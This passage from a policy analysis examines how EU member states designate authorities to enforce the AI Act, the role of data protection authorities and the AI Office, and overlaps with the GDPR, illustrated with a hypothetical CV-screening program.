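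Italy was among the five, even though the Garante had already acted against Foodinho, Deliveroo and OpenAI, so a long enforcement record was not enough to secure a role. Pinto contrasts the cautious and demanding German DPA, which lost out, with the CNIL, which is on good terms with businesses and received a large share of the work. The Garante's clash with OpenAI would fit that pattern, but three countries are too few to show that governments punished strict regulators.

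The most recent overview, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 1 September 2026), covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It identifies 72 bodies with AI Act duties, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. About two thirds of the countries divide the work among existing authorities. Eight concentrate it in one main body, which in the Netherlands is the DPA. Austria and Belgium chose their communications regulators. The article gives no total for DPAs, so it doesn't show whether their share has grown since July 2025.

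In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those choices were still awaiting final adoption at home. Only Luxembourg had chosen its DPA. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia had chosen communications regulators, Latvia its consumer protection authority, Italy its cybersecurity agency, Spain its new AI agency, and Ireland a government minister. On this evidence, governments have largely ignored the EDPB's advice about contact points.

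The totals differ partly because the sources count different things. The Commission lists only one contact point per country, and only after the government has notified it. Cabas Arráiz includes bodies that he found in national laws and decrees before they reached the Commission's list. Timing does not explain the whole difference, though. The 14 designs in Pinto's study add up to 70 market surveillance authorities, while Cabas Arráiz found 41 in 30 countries a year later, so his database must leave out many sectoral bodies. Pinto left out product inspectorates that gained AI duties unless a national law or draft named them. The law firm CMS's figure of about 2,000 presumably includes far more of these inspectorates.

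The table combines the three sources with statements from national authorities. Many entries are based on the July 2025 designs, which may have changed since.

| Position of the DPA | Member states |
|---|---|
| Main authority or single point of contact | Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| One of several market surveillance authorities | Bulgaria (proposal only), Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, Slovenia, Spain |
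| No role as a market surveillance authority | Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland |
| Unclear from these sources | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |

### Four different choices

Longinidou reports that the Dutch DPA and other national supervisors jointly advised the government to make the DPA the main market surveillance authority, with sector supervisors covering their own fields. This advice is more persuasive than the EDPB's recommendation of its own members because it had the support of other regulators, which might have wanted the work themselves.

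Malta gave its DPA a substantial but shared role. In May 2025 the DPA's head, Ian Deguara, said that his authority would supervise certain high-risk systems in the sensitive areas (IDPC, *Interview with MLex*, 2025). The Malta Digital Innovation Authority would be another market surveillance authority. Deguara wanted the bodies involved to meet regularly in a national committee and to sign written agreements with each other. Two months later Pinto found no formal designation, so she left Malta out of her 14 designs, which is another reason counts from the same year can disagree.

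Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of networks such as telecoms and energy. The draft law also created a new body within the agency, possibly to meet the independence conditions of Article 74(8). The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, cleared the law in July 2026. The agency announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was taking up its central role in implementing the Act immediately. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision to put supervision in one agency in its statement *KI-MIG* and called for the agency to build capacity quickly.

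German companies will still deal with their DPAs. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a post on a data protection blog, argues that DPAs usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. That is plausible for a deployer like the supermarket chain, because many of the AI Act's duties fall on the provider.

Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA. Longinidou expected this to leave the Spanish DPA's role largely unchanged, but the later design described in Pinto's study made the DPA a market surveillance authority as well. A new agency can organise itself around the AI Act from the start, but Pinto notes that it may take longer than an existing body to become fully operational.

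### Which countries are late

Thirteen member states had not publicly announced their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. By September 2026, Cabas Arráiz listed only Bulgaria as still having no defined structure, but the other 26 had not necessarily finished. In the Commission's spring list, the choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were provisional, and 19 countries had no entry, though some of them may just have been slow to notify the Commission.

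The preamble to the AI Act's 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex cites delays in setting up national authorities, along with missing technical standards, as a reason to postpone the high-risk requirements. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The bans already apply, so a country without a working authority has no national body to enforce them under the Act.

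## Can they work with the AI Office, and do they have the staff and independence?

Suppose an Irish company develops a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It builds the program on its own general-purpose model and sells it to one employer in Germany and another in the Netherlands. The first sale comes after 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's requirements for hiring systems start to apply. At least five public bodies would each supervise part of the arrangement.

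| Company | Supervisor under the AI Act | Supervisor under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Developer in Ireland | AI Office | Irish DPA |
| Employer in Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | German DPA |
| Employer in the Netherlands | Dutch DPA | Dutch DPA |

The AI Office's place in the table comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal published on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and which entered into force three days later. Under the amended Article 75, the Irish developer answers to the AI Office because it built both the program and the model. The same would be true if another company in its group had built the model. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide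 themselves, but not for hiring. The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if it belongs to the provider's group, so both employers stay under national supervision.

The developer's choice of model therefore determines who regulates it. If a rival built the same program on another company's model, national authorities would supervise the rival. They might need the AI Office's help to learn about the model. *Article 75* gives the AI Office 30 days to send whatever it considers relevant, and the amendment didn't change that rule. But the AI Office would supervise the rival's program if it were part of a job site that the EU had designated as a very large online platform.

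A program already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling the same version. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For a private employer using an older program, the GDPR, enforced by the DPA, could remain the main check for years.

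### Who can demand documents

Suppose a rejected applicant in Germany complains to the DPA that the program ranks women lower. Besides questioning the employer under the GDPR, the DPA may want documents the AI Act requires, such as the developer's test results, which it would request under Article 77 of the AI Act.

Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act*, a map of the Act's governance from November 2024, shows that the original article covered only high-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas. The original article also let bodies that protect fundamental rights ask for a system to be tested. Under the amended article, these bodies request documents through the relevant market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, bodies such as DPAs keep any power they already have to ask companies directly.

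The German DPA would ask the Bundesnetzagentur for the employer's records. It would probably have to ask the AI Office for the developer's test results, because the AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises. But Article 75a, which the amendment adds, restricts information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the DPA wants the results for a GDPR case. Article 77 probably allows the transfer anyway, since it exists to help bodies such as the DPA do their own work. Still, a developer would have an argument that Article 75a forbids it.

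The German DPA might also suspect that the developer has broken the AI Act. It can't formally ask the AI Office to take up the case, because Article 75 reserves such requests for market surveillance authorities. They apply through their country's single point of contact, and the AI Office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. The Dutch DPA is a market surveillance authority and could make such a request itself, but the German DPA would have to persuade the Bundesnetzagentur to make one, or submit a complaint as anyone else can, without the four-month deadline.

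If the AI Office takes up the case, it can inspect and seal premises, order the developer to explain the system and impose fines. It can add penalties for each day that the developer fails to comply, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can also accept binding commitments from the developer and close the case. National authorities must help when the AI Office needs them, and they can carry out inspections at its request. A DPA that is a market surveillance authority could therefore collect evidence for a case that the AI Office decides.

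### Conflicting results and double fines

Two authorities can reach different results without contradicting each other. For example, the AI Office might find that the developer designed the program so that a recruiter can overrule it, while the German DPA finds that the employer's recruiters never overrule it.

Testing for bias is more difficult. To find out whether the program disadvantages an ethnic group, the developer may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act allows companies to use such data for this purpose where strictly necessary. That permission originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI. The AI Office could conclude that the developer tested too little, while the Irish DPA could conclude that it used more sensitive data than it needed. This looks like one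 of the overlaps between the two laws where Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds "tension and inconsistency".

The German and Dutch DPAs could also disagree. The two employers are separate controllers, each making decisions about its own applicants, so neither authority would lead a joint case. Different results would be correct if one employer reviewed the rankings carefully and the other didn't, but harder to defend if both employers behaved identically.

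The same conduct can also lead to two fines. The developer might breach both the GDPR's accuracy principle and the AI Act's rules on data quality if it trained the program on inaccurate data about applicants. The maximum fines are 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 3% for most breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the amendment's preamble, authorities should respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence, and take account of final fines for the same conduct so that the total stays proportionate. The passage mainly concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, but also mentions fines under other EU and national rules.

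Article 99(7) of the AI Act requires any authority setting a fine, including the AI Office, to consider fines that others have already imposed for the same activity. This may make the second fine smaller, but it doesn't prevent a second investigation, with its own document requests and legal costs.

### How the authorities coordinate

FPF's map shows the European AI Board with one representative for each member state and the EDPS as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. A national DPA's views may reach the Board through its country's representative, but the EDPB has no seat.

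The AI Office sent the EDPB a letter in August 2024, and the EDPB replied that November. In December the EDPB issued a statement on "the need to clarify the substantive and regulatory enforcement interplay" between the GDPR and other digital laws, especially the AI Act, according to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*.

The Commission and the EDPB then began drafting joint guidelines on the two laws. In March 2026 an EU official said the guidelines would not wait for the AI Act to be amended, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*. The official expected a draft for public consultation within months. By mid-June there was still no draft, though Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, thought the final version could come by the end of the year.

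No draft has appeared since, and that timetable now looks unrealistic. The EDPB (2026) took seven weeks just to collect comments on its guidelines about the GDPR and the DSA. The four public authorities that commented were concerned with legal certainty, practical cooperation with DPAs and avoiding conflicting enforcement.

The joint guidelines may not settle those matters for AI. Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a 2026 conference in Dublin that they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, and promised concrete examples. One possible simplification is a single document for both the DPIA and the fundamental rights impact assessment. That would help a town council that used the CV program, since public bodies may need both. But her list is mostly about how companies and other users comply, so an employer could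 follow the guidelines and still not know which authority would act first.

The EDPB and the EDPS also tried to influence the amendment itself through a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026. They supported simpler rules but insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026). They also feared that some of the changes would create legal uncertainty, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. Article 75a's limit on the use of information suggests that this fear was reasonable.

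The final law requires cooperation in some cases. Companies can test AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials under official supervision. If a system uses personal data, DPAs must help supervise that use. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. National AI authorities that want to publish guidance in an area covered by another EU law must also consult the authorities responsible for that law, "as appropriate". For example, the Bundesnetzagentur would almost certainly have to consult the DPAs before advising employers on CV screening.

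### What regulators said at FPF's symposium

In October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum's Brussels symposium held a panel on AI enforcement subtitled "A Case of Double Jeopardy?". The speakers agreed that authorities would have to cooperate, but FPF's report on the event doesn't record a direct answer to the subtitle's question.

Yordanka Ivanova of the AI Office said that member states were free to organise enforcement according to their resources. She added that the Act would require close cooperation with the authorities that protect fundamental rights even where a country centralised enforcement. Sven Stevenson, who directs the Dutch DPA's work on algorithms, said that a DPA's role as market surveillance authority was completely different from its role under the GDPR. He said his authority was familiar with the subjects but was having to learn a new regulatory framework. He added that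 a serious incident with a high-risk system may also raise GDPR issues.

Stevenson's remarks partly weaken the EDPB's argument that their experience makes DPAs the natural choice. His remarks deserve some weight because his authority was preparing for the role and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting, explained that when a provider follows the official standards, its system is presumed to comply and the authority has to prove otherwise, whereas under the GDPR the controller must be able to show that it complies. A DPA used to asking companies for their justification would have to produce its own technical evidence.

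In the closing session, Wiewiórowski said he expected the EDPS's task to be relatively simple and the national DPAs' task to be harder, because they would have to work with many other regulators. The report notes concern about the DPAs' unclear role. In the opening speech, Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had suggested Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum as a model. In that forum, regulators deal with problems that fall under more than one of them.

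### Do they have enough staff?

Stevenson said that his authority had the "luxury" of extra money, which came with the job of coordinating the supervision of algorithms. His choice of word suggests that other DPAs were less well funded. It is hard to say how large the gap was without comparable current figures on national budgets, staff and caseloads, and the best evidence is what the authorities manage to do.

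When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Chinese companies behind it had no European base, so no single DPA was in charge and any of them could act. Italy's Garante asked the companies for information, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Within days, the Garante restricted their use of Italians' data. The Irish and French authorities also took up the case. The episode shows that a DPA can react quickly to a popular new product, but several may spend time on the same one.

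Vincenzo Tiani of FPF said that DPAs cannot investigate every new product. He is surely right, given how many there are, but all regulators choose their cases, and the choice matters more when they have few staff. DeepSeek attracted attention because it was famous. A DPA would probably investigate a little-known hiring program only if an applicant complained, and she may never learn that software rejected her.

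The one-stop-shop rule adds to the pressure on Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European base. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global companies about AI agents and model training. The Commission often engages with companies before or alongside any formal inquiry.

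The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of such work. It has about seven pages on the legal basis for using data and about one on automated decisions. That emphasis is understandable for an authority that deals mainly with the developers of large models, but it prepares the authority less well for a case about CV screening.

The AI Office also has a staffing problem. In July 2026 it reportedly had 36 people working on evaluations. That figure isn't directly comparable to the staff of a DPA, which also handles complaints about things like cameras and marketing emails. But the amendment adopted that month gave the AI Office a large new group of systems to supervise, in addition to the models. The law now entitles it to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. It can recover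 the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules. It can also borrow experts from national authorities if they agree, but this would take specialists away from authorities that may already have too few.

### Are they independent?

Article 52 of the GDPR requires each DPA to act with "complete independence". Its members must stay free from direct or indirect outside influence, and may not seek or take instructions from anyone or hold a job incompatible with their duties. The member state must give the DPA the staff, money and premises it needs, let it choose its own staff and give it a separate public budget. A government can still weaken a DPA by underfunding it, but it breaks the law if it tells the DPA which company to investigate.

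The AI Act sets looser requirements for market surveillance authorities than the GDPR does for data protection authorities. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties. Member states must give them adequate resources and enough staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. But unlike the GDPR, the article doesn't ban taking instructions from others, and an inspectorate inside a ministry can qualify. Stricter conditions apply only to policing and the other sensitive uses in Article 74(8). The amendment left this part of Article 70 unchanged.

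| | DPA | Market surveillance authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Separate public authority | May be part of a ministry | Part of the European Commission |
| Rule on independence | Complete independence, with an express ban on instructions | Must act independently and impartially | No separate guarantee from the rest of the Commission |
| Resources | State must provide what it needs, with a separate budget | State must provide adequate resources | Adequate resources, subject to the EU budget procedure |

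The AI Office belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. Ivanova told the 2024 symposium that its tasks included keeping AI policy consistent with the Commission's other priorities and supporting AI innovation. Those tasks are reasonable for a policy department but awkward for an enforcer, which may have to fine a company whose investment the Commission wants.

The tension was present in November 2026, when the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents while Brussels was considering a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Nothing suggests that one affected the other, but outsiders have no way to check. Civil society groups were urging EU leaders at the time to support full enforcement.

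Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen, who work on AI policy, have argued for an independent EU enforcer. Its main advantage would be that the officials deciding whether to open a case would no longer work for the institution that negotiates trade and promotes European industry. It could also have guarantees like those in Article 52.

The best reply, implied by the amendment's preamble, is that the Commission already supervises general-purpose models and very large platforms, so adding the systems built on them keeps related cases together. A separate agency would need new legislation and time to hire, and it would compete for the same few specialists. The Commission also enforces competition law against large companies without being independent of its political leadership, and the EU's courts review its decisions. The amendment gives the Court of Justice full power to cancel, reduce or increase the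 AI Office's fines.

That reply is persuasive about speed and expertise but weaker on independence. Most of the new safeguards protect companies from overreach by the AI Office, by letting them see the file, respond to preliminary findings and go to court. There is much less protection against inaction. The AI Office must give a national authority its reasons for declining a case, but it does not have to publish them. Under the GDPR, a person whose complaint a DPA ignores for three months can take the DPA to court.
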